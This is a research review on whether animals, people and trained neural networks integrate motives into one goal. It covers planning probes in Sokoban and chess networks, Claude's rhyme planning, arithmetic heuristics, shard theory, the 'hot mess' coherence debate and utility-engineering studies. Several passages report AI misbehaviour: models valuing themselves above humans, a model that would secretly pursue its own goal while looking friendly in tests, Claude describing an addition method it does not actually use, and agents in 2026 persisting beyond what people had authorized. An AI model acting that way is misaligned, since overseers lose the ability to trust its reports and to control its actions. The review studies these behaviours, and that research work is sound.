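In 1996, Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover reported that rats can make quite fine trades between very different rewards. In their experiments, described in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014), rats chose between sugar solution and electrical pulses to a part of the brain where stimulation is rewarding. The rats took account of how much of the other reward they were giving up, and they valued pulses and sugar together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent the value of all competing rewards on a single dimension.

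The rats' choices fit a single ranking, at least for these two rewards. But as Spurrett points out, the claim that the brain represents a common currency goes further, and Shizgal and Conover only inferred it from the choices.

Brain recordings make the inference more plausible. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, responded to the value of the juice it chose, whichever juice that was. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher later scanned people's brains and found an area nearby where activity rose with the value of both food and money. This is the best direct evidence for integration, but neither experiment tested trade-offs between reward and danger.

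An animal's motives also share one body, which forces some unity on them. Spurrett (2018), in *Affording Affordances*, gives the example of a hungry, thirsty animal with food on one side of its head and water on the other. It has only one mouth, so it can't take both at once. Nordli and Todd report that all vertebrates have much the same circuit for dealing with this problem. The basal ganglia hold back most possible movements and release the selected ones.

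An animal that can only do one thing at a time doesn't have to compare values, though. The hormone that stops a sea slug from eating its eggs switches feeding off. Spurrett points out that this is less efficient than a comparison, because a slug laying eggs beside other food misses the meal. Rats can evidently do better, which suggests that selection has favored comparing values in at least some lineages.

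### Actions that compete

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has proposed that the brain can choose between actions without a central system evaluating them all first. An affordance is an action that the environment makes possible for an animal, such as grasping a branch. Under his affordance competition hypothesis, the brain starts preparing several available actions at once. The groups of neurons preparing them inhibit one another, while information about hunger, danger and likely reward strengthens some groups and weakens others. The animal performs the action whose neurons win this competition.

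A simple model shows how this could work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activity of the neurons preparing two actions, and let $I_a$ and $I_b$ be the support each receives from the animal's needs and surroundings. Activity changes at the rates

$$\dot a = -a + \max(0,\ I_a - 1.5\,b), \qquad \dot b = -b + \max(0,\ I_b - 1.5\,a)$$

Suppose drinking has support of 10 and fleeing has support of 12. An animal at rest flees. But if it is already drinking, its drinking activity of 10 inhibits fleeing by 15, so it keeps drinking until support for fleeing rises above 15. The same needs and the same predator lead to different actions, depending on what the animal was doing before.

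A central valuer that counted the effort of switching could behave in the same way, so this apparent failure to rank drinking and fleeing consistently doesn't rule one out. Evidence from inside the brain is more useful. In 2005, Cisek and John Kalaska showed monkeys two targets they might have to reach for, then a cue indicating the correct one. Neurons in an area that prepares movements were active for both reaches until the cue appeared, and then activity for the wrong reach died away.

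The experiment is good evidence that brains prepare competing actions before choosing. It doesn't show where brains compare values, because the monkeys were following a cue and both reaches could earn the same reward.

Cisek's account also needs something to determine how much support each action gets, and preferences in Spurrett's sense could do this. Competition and central valuation are therefore more alike than they seem, but the two accounts still differ on whether the same values enter every competition or whether the exchange rate between rewards can vary from one competition to another. Researchers could test this by having a monkey choose between juice and water, sometimes by moving its eyes and sometimes by moving its arm. If valuation is central, the monkey should trade juice for water at the same rate either way, once the researchers have allowed for the effort of each movement.

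### Do people's plans unify their motives?

People can spend 40 years saving for a pension, and they can try to change desires they disapprove of. Some take this as a sign that better planning gradually brings an animal's motives under one set of goals. Others point out that people still have the drives that make saving and dieting difficult.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander suggests that willpower may be a contest between a planning module and older instincts, decided partly by built-in rules and partly by how well each has done before. He doesn't know how true this is. He expects that AI systems trained by gradient descent could also start with something like reflexes, develop a planner later, and have weak willpower until the planner improved.

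Better planning could bring more of a person's behavior under deliberate control without making all their plans serve the same goal. Alexander knows that evolution gave him a sex drive because it led to reproduction, but knowing this hasn't made him want to maximize his number of descendants. He wants children because he likes them, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

Planning also gives people more to be torn about. Unlike a rat, a person can feel torn between a career and a year abroad, because they can imagine both. The same ability may help them find a plan that reconciles the two.

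In a 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, 205 adults carried beepers for a week and reported their desires when prompted. People with more self-control tended to report less conflict between their desires and their other goals. This fits the view that people can bring their motives into better order. But the study compared people at one time, so it doesn't show that planning caused the difference. People with more self-control may have had weaker temptations.

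Samuelson and Swinkels's animal feels torn while maximizing one utility function, so the fact that people feel torn is also not enough to show that they lack a single goal. Stronger evidence comes from people whose preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose someone values money at its amount divided by one plus the delay in months, and she can have $60 in ten months or $100 in eleven. The $60 is now worth 60/11, or about 5.5, to her and the $100 is worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so she plans to wait for the $100. Ten months later, the $60 is worth 60 to her and the $100 only 50, so she takes the $60.

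She wants only money and can compare the two amounts on a single scale at any moment, yet she still works against her own plan. Spurrett notes that economists object to this pattern of choices because it makes people exploitable, while behavioral psychologists see the same choices as consistent reward-seeking.

People often try to control their later choices, for example by putting the cashews away before dinner. This may look like one motive fighting another, but it makes sense even for someone who knows she would resist, if she finds resisting unpleasant. Samuelson and Swinkels point out a difference that could help separate the two explanations. Someone who only wants to avoid temptation needs the cashews out of sight, while someone who expects her preferences to reverse needs them out of reach. If she would pay to lock them in a glass cabinet but not to put them behind an unlocked wooden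 door, she probably expects to change her mind. (The test isn't perfect, because knowing that she can't have the cashews might also make them less tempting.)

People can pursue one goal for decades, which experiments haven't shown in any other animal. But someone saving for a pension may also be raising children, looking after a friend and trying to write a novel, and her pension plan doesn't determine how much of each to give up for the others. The evidence supports a modest version of the trend, in which planning helps people coordinate their motives without replacing them with a single goal.

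## Do trained networks plan internally or rely on collections of heuristics?

Trained networks both plan internally and rely on collections of heuristics, sometimes within a single network. Networks that play Sokoban and chess can work out later moves before choosing the next one, while several language models do arithmetic by combining thousands of narrow rules. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does both. It picks some of its rhymes before writing the lines that end with them, but it adds numbers with shortcuts.

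Researchers mostly have to infer planning in animals from behavior, for example by making a food unappealing and counting how often the animal still presses a lever for it. With a network, they can read and change any number it computes, which should make it easier to tell a robot that searches a map from one that looks up its moves in a table.

### Finding a plan and changing it

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (activations) into another. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as which way a game-playing network will push a box several moves later. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. It gives each answer the score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations, and picks the answer with the highest score.

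Suppose a network has only two activations, $g = (1, 2)$, and a probe's weights are $(2, -1)$ for "left" and $(-1, 1)$ for "right". "Left" scores 0 and "right" scores 1, so the probe predicts that the box will go right.

This doesn't show that the network uses the information. The table of first moves also contained the whole map, but the robot only ever looked up one entry. To test whether the network uses it, researchers edit the activations and see whether its behavior changes to match. One way is to add the probe's weights for "left" to the activations, which gives $g' = (3, 1)$. "Left" then scores 5 and "right" scores −2. If the network now pushes the box left, the activations were probably part of how it chose the move.

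Researchers also use activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

Probing a network and editing it both need controls. A flexible probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. An edit might change behavior just by disrupting the network, so they compare its effect with that of similar-sized edits that have no particular meaning.

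### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained for 250 million moves on 8-by-8 grids with four boxes. Its designers gave it no world model or planning algorithm, but it ran three rounds of computation before each move.

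Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would track, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to read these directions from the 32 activations at the matching position in each layer. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Across a whole grid, their combined readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

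These routes developed while the network was computing. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some puzzles the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' readings predicted the network's later actions more accurately.

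The researchers then built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. They compared these results with edits that used the weights of random, untrained probes:

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
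|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one. But the timing of its development also fits, since during training it began to solve more puzzles when given extra time only once the probes could reliably detect its plans.

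The result also bears on the most serious doubt about the argument from novelty, which is that gradient descent might never build a search procedure because a partly built one is useless. In Sokoban, gradient descent built something that closely resembles a search without anyone rewarding the search itself. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

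### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network processes each board position in a single pass and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

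Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules wouldn't solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any that a weaker version of Leela could solve or that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn can take it. The move looks bad unless the player sees that, after Black takes the knight, White can checkmate with a rook.

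Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, using activations from a slightly altered board on which Leela no longer rated the winning move best. In a middle layer, patching the square where the rook would land two turns later had an average effect equivalent to the probability of the right move falling from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

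They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect equivalent to the probability of the correct move falling from 50% to 18% or lower. A simple probe on the trained network could predict where the player's next piece would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

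These experiments show that Leela looks ahead in some hard positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary ones. They also follow only a single line of play, so they don't show that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves, but that how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

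A network can look ahead and still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", to see whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It argues that learned priors, the expectations about good moves that the network picked up in training, can override the look-ahead. Similarly, overtrained mice still knew which flavor the lever produced but pressed it anyway.

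Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network about what selection for success produces, because this version of Leela learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version had run with the search program. The Sokoban network did not learn this way. Training a network to reproduce the output of a search may make it especially likely to develop a search of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested for systems that predict people.

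### Rhymes chosen a line ahead

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. This might be expected because language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", units that often stand for a recognizable idea such as a word or a sound.

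Researchers gave a language model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line, setting up a comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model changed both the line's wording and its ending.

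In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers turned on the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that made sense of it. In the original couplet, the same kind of edit had an effect only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their approximation of the model may have missed some plans. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they describe are ones where it worked.

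Other models may write rhymes without choosing them in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 open models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that called for a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the other 13 models almost always kept the old one.

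In most of those 13 models, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, so they seem to use that word directly when they produce the rhyme. Probes may have found rhyme information at the line break only because the network had recently read the word. A researcher who used only probes would have mistakenly concluded that several models plan at the line break.

Gemma's success is also more modest than Claude's. Ma and Rui measured whether the line ended with the right sound, not whether the model had chosen a particular word in advance, and they used only five pairs of prompts. A model could keep track of the sound throughout the line and still not choose the word until the end.

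*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if the same representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that lead to it. Some models meet this standard in simple sentences. For example, they represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and removing the representation changes what they write. In couplets, models often choose a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Claude's choice of "like" before "rabbit" seems to meet the standard.

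Even Claude's couplet is a less clear example of planning than the Sokoban network's routes. Two candidate words were active at the line break, but the experiments don't show that the model predicted how the line would turn out with each word and compared the results. The models are also fairly old or small, and the tests cover only their activations. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering could plan in words even if it never chose a rhyme in advance.

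### Arithmetic by many small rules

People usually learn addition as a short, exact procedure that works for numbers of any length, and descriptions of it are common in the text that language models train on. If training favored compact general procedures, addition would be a good place to find one.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in four language models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters. Using activation patching, they found that a small share of neurons did most of the computation for problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 1.5% of each layer, were enough to do this.

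Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range a little more likely. Others responded to even numbers, or to the range that one of the numbers in the problem fell in.

Suppose a model applies three rules to 226 − 68. One favors answers from 150 to 180, another favors answers ending in 8, and a third favors answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three, so the model gets the right answer even though no single rule performs the subtraction.

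To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. On problems where that rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

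Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar method for small sums. To add 36 and 59, it estimates that the answer is near 92 and separately looks up that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, its answer described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Arithmetic is poor evidence against planning, because adding two numbers doesn't require choosing among actions with different results. It is more relevant to the argument that training will find a general procedure because such a procedure takes less space than a table of answers. There are 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers that add up to 1,000 or less. Llama3-8B solves problems in this range, with some mistakes, using about 3,200 important neurons per operation. So a collection of heuristics can also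 be far smaller than a table, and training may find it sooner than an exact procedure.

But the models Nikankin and colleagues studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, and the school method needs separate digits. A model that read numbers one digit at a time might learn a different method.

Heuristics can also be more flexible than the word suggests, because the same small rule can serve many tasks, including as one step in a longer calculation. For example, the feature Claude uses to add 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

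### Cheese or the top-right corner

The networks in Sokoban and chess had one clear objective, so those studies revealed little about competing goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose training had left its objective unclear. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore earned similar rewards, as finding doors and finding red things would in Hubinger and colleagues' imagined mazes.

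When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

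The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect a system that considered only path length, since cheese on the other side of a wall can be many steps away. The network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 sets of activations that tracked where the cheese was. They replaced these with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could often make the network head for a spot they chose by raising one activation out of 32,768.

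The researchers could also weaken cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking with separate edits, which did not interfere with each other when combined. This suggests that at least partly separate mechanisms produce the two tendencies. An observer could still fit one utility function to the network, with a value for the corner and a value for cheese that rises as the cheese gets closer.

It is less clear that the 11 sets of activations represent a goal. They track where the cheese is, so changing them may be more like moving the cheese than making it more or less attractive. Outcome devaluation distinguishes the two in rats, but Mini and colleagues had no equivalent test. They also didn't test whether the network plans its route.

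### Shard theory and the case for merging

Mini and colleagues' results fit shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022. Turner also supervised the maze study. According to CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), human values are influences on decisions that are created by reward and become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. Suppose a person tells a joke and is rewarded by a friend's smile. The thoughts that led to the joke become stronger and more general, and over time they grow into a shard that favors friendship when friends are around or come to mind.

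Pope applies the same idea to AI. In an interview with him, the podcast AXRP (2023) asks whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless optimizer of one utility function or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theory favors the mishmash because training strengthens whatever computations came before a reward, which is the same reason the critics of strong coherence give.

Shard theory allows for networks that plan. An entry on the theory on the forum LessWrong suggests that individual shards in a large network could be quite intelligent and could in effect negotiate with each other. That might explain why people act against their better judgment, and why their values can change when they reflect on them.

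Critics also have reason to expect shards to merge through negotiation. Two shards that block each other could both gain from a deal, as Wentworth and Lorell do when sharing their pizza, and further training would reinforce the deal wherever it raised the score. After enough such deals, a single utility function might describe the whole network.

The maze network shows both the appeal and the weakness of this reply. In training, the cheese was never far from the corner, so the network did not have to choose between them. If the researchers had then trained it with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, heading for the corner would have reduced its reward, and gradient descent would probably have weakened that tendency. More training in the original mazes would not have had this effect, because heading for the corner there also led toward the cheese.

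We have little evidence about what further training does to a collection of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, from when it first did arithmetic well to the end of its training, a period about five times as long as the training before it. Its rules built up gradually, and no general procedure replaced them. But rules for arithmetic aren't motives and don't have to compete for control of behavior. A better test would compare saved copies of a network like the one in the maze study, from different stages of training on conflicting rewards, to see whether the rate at which it traded one reward against another became steadier.

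### Plans that last as long as the task

Together, these studies show that training can produce real planning without anyone programming it, at least in a game where careless moves are fatal. Training can also leave heuristics in place where they work well enough, and the same model may use both.

The studies provide much less evidence about what the planning is for. Bush and colleagues could make the Sokoban network take a longer route, but it still pushed the boxes onto the targets. They changed its plan without changing its goal or finding out whether and how the network represents that goal. Mini and colleagues found something closer to a goal but didn't look for a plan. In Claude's poems, the planned word works as a small goal that shapes the words before it, but this goal lasts only until the end of the line and exists only because someone asked for a poem.

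None of these studies shows unified goal pursuit, and most of them couldn't have. A network that only plays Sokoban, like a chess program, is unified simply because it has one task. To test for unified goal pursuit, researchers would need a model that does many unrelated things, such as playing chess, writing letters and booking travel. They would have to find a representation that guides its behavior in all of them, then change it and see whether the behavior in every task shifts towards the same new end. They would also have to check that the representation stays the same when the model's instructions change, to rule out that it merely represents the current instructions.

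## Do AI models become more coherent as they become more capable?

More capable AI models are more coherent by some measures but not by others. Larger language models state preferences that fit a single utility function better than those of smaller models, and newer models can stay on track through much longer tasks. But the errors that remain do not reliably become more consistent, and models' stated preferences seem to have little effect on how well they work.

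### Sixty entities in order of intelligence

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less coherently it tends to behave. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

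Entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. This was true among living things, among AI models and among institutions. The raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The survey measured opinions, and the raters often disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence. The wording may partly explain this, because the question covered both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company might do badly on the first measure because it has many goals, but well on the second because its departments rarely get in each other's way. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may find it harder to understand what clever animals are doing. If so, a crow could look less coherent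 than a sea anemone even if the two were equally coherent.

Even if the raters were right, a less coherent entity can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. By this measure, an entity with a capability of 100 and a share of only 30% scores 30, while one with a capability of 10 and a share of 90% scores 9. One commenter thought Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is more capable now.

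### Splitting a model's errors in two

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

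Suppose a model writes the same program 30 times, and six of its attempts pass a particular test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of perfect. The squared bias is therefore 0.64 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.80, or 20%. If a better model passes 24 times out of 30, the squared bias is only 0.04, but the variance is still 0.16, and error-incoherence is 80%. In general, for a single test with pass rate $p$,

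$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2 + p(1-p)} = p$$

On any one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence goes up as the model improves, until the model passes every time and has no error left to divide. Over many tests it doesn't have to go up, because a model can also improve by going from always failing some tests to always passing them.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, a benchmark of real software bugs, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 answers to each question, after checking that the overall averages stabilized at about that number.

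Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or, when fixing software, took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

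When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on nearly every attempt. They chose this example because its answers were among the most variable. Still, a model with a firm goal of staying switched on would presumably settle on one answer, honest or not.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

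Hägele and colleagues also built something close to a mesa-optimizer. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

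### When a better model looks less coherent

Suppose a company replaces one model with another that makes far fewer errors:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error from variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Consistent error (squared bias) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 80% |

Error-incoherence has more than tripled, even though the new model is both less erratic and less consistently wrong than the old one. Anyone who read only the last row might think the model had become more erratic.

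LessWrong user RobertM made this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, using the example of a model with even smaller errors. Such a model could have very high error-incoherence and still be able to pursue goals that people don't want. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also argued that the paper overstated its results on size, since in most of its experiments larger models were about as consistent in their errors as smaller ones, or more consistent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups.

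RobertM's objection to the bowl experiment is also good. The small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, and there is no evidence that they were aiming for a different point. Their bias therefore can't represent a wrong goal, and how fast it fell is weak evidence of how fast a wrong goal would disappear.

A co-author of the paper replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. The team revised its blog post, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

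In a longer reply, the team defended the measure itself. AI companies train models to make fewer errors of any kind, so it is useful to know which kind will remain. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But RobertM had already pointed out, in reply to another commenter, that such a model could seem friendly and merely error-prone during testing. This seriously weakens the team's defense, because the method can detect a consistent bias only if it appears during the tests.

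Other readers questioned the finding about reasoning length. One called it trivial, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are random, but a model could fail a hard test in the same way every time. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises the better objection that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If a quick reading of a question supports only B, while longer arguments can be made for A and C too, longer attempts will give more varied answers whatever model produces them. The finding would then reflect the questions more than the models, although long attempts would still fail inconsistently.

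It would help to know why the errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values badly. A researcher could repeat the instruction just before the agent decides. If the agent then acted correctly, its values were probably fine and it had only lost track of the instruction.

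The models that Hägele and colleagues studied in summer 2025 were among the best available at the time, but much more capable ones have since appeared. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on these newer models.

### Staying on track for hours

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, provides some evidence about newer models. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two models Anthropic released in the same year. In March, METR made a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable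 with its current tasks.

To complete longer tasks as reliably, a model must make fewer uncorrected errors per step. Suppose a task takes one step a minute and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A model that finishes 60-minute tasks half the time can make errors on about 1.1% of steps, but to finish 320-minute tasks half the time, it can make errors on only about 0.2%. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it can make them on about 2% of steps and still finish half of the 320-minute tasks. Longer horizons therefore suggest that models have become more accurate at each step, better at recovering from their errors, or both.

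A model's time horizon on METR's benchmark can grow while its error-incoherence rises. One commenter thought it ridiculous to suggest that capable agents were becoming less coherent while the AI industry was competing to do well on that benchmark, but a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence describes how inconsistent its failures are. A model with a five-hour horizon might complete every five-hour task on half its attempts, or always complete half of the tasks and never complete the others. If each task counts as a pass or a failure, error-incoherence is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

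METR's results support Soares's argument that long tasks reward persistence. Models can evidently keep working towards the same target for hours, despite setbacks. But METR chooses the target, so the results don't show that a model carries any goal of its own from one task to the next. In several incidents in 2026, agents persisted beyond what people had authorized, so persistence can be dangerous whether or not an agent has a goal of its own.

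### Preferences that models state

The best evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from asking models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tested whether a single utility function could fit the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which allows for some randomness. Each outcome $i$ has an average utility $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

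$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* found that utility functions fitted the choices of larger language models better than those of smaller ones. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, including reported cases of models valuing themselves above humans. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, the Center for AI Safety presented the results as evidence that models develop utility functions of their own.

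This is evidence of coherence in the same sense as the monkeys' choices between juices, but the monkeys' choices determined what they drank. A language model can say it would rather save one group of people than another without having to act on that preference. Larger models might just be better at judging outcomes consistently, much as a well-informed person can give consistent answers about policies they would never campaign for.

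Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect what they do. They first repeated the pairwise choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each outcome was either a policy or a number of lives saved in one religious group, nationality or animal species. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted a utility function to some of the choices and used it to predict others. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, so the stated preferences were again very consistent.

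The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The researchers told them that each piece was an entry in a competition, and that if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each entry.

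The researchers also changed the instructions in other ways, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the first entry won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
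| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, which combines 8,400 comparisons, is within the margin of error of chance, and no model showed a clear effect on any of the four tasks. A plea for effort, by contrast, clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The experiment varied the value of a result, as outcome devaluation does, and the models' stated preferences failed the test. Perhaps the models didn't take the sponsor's promise seriously, but they did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they didn't ignore what they were told about the sponsor. However, developers train models not to help with harmful requests, so the models may have been reacting to a familiar kind of request without weighing its results.

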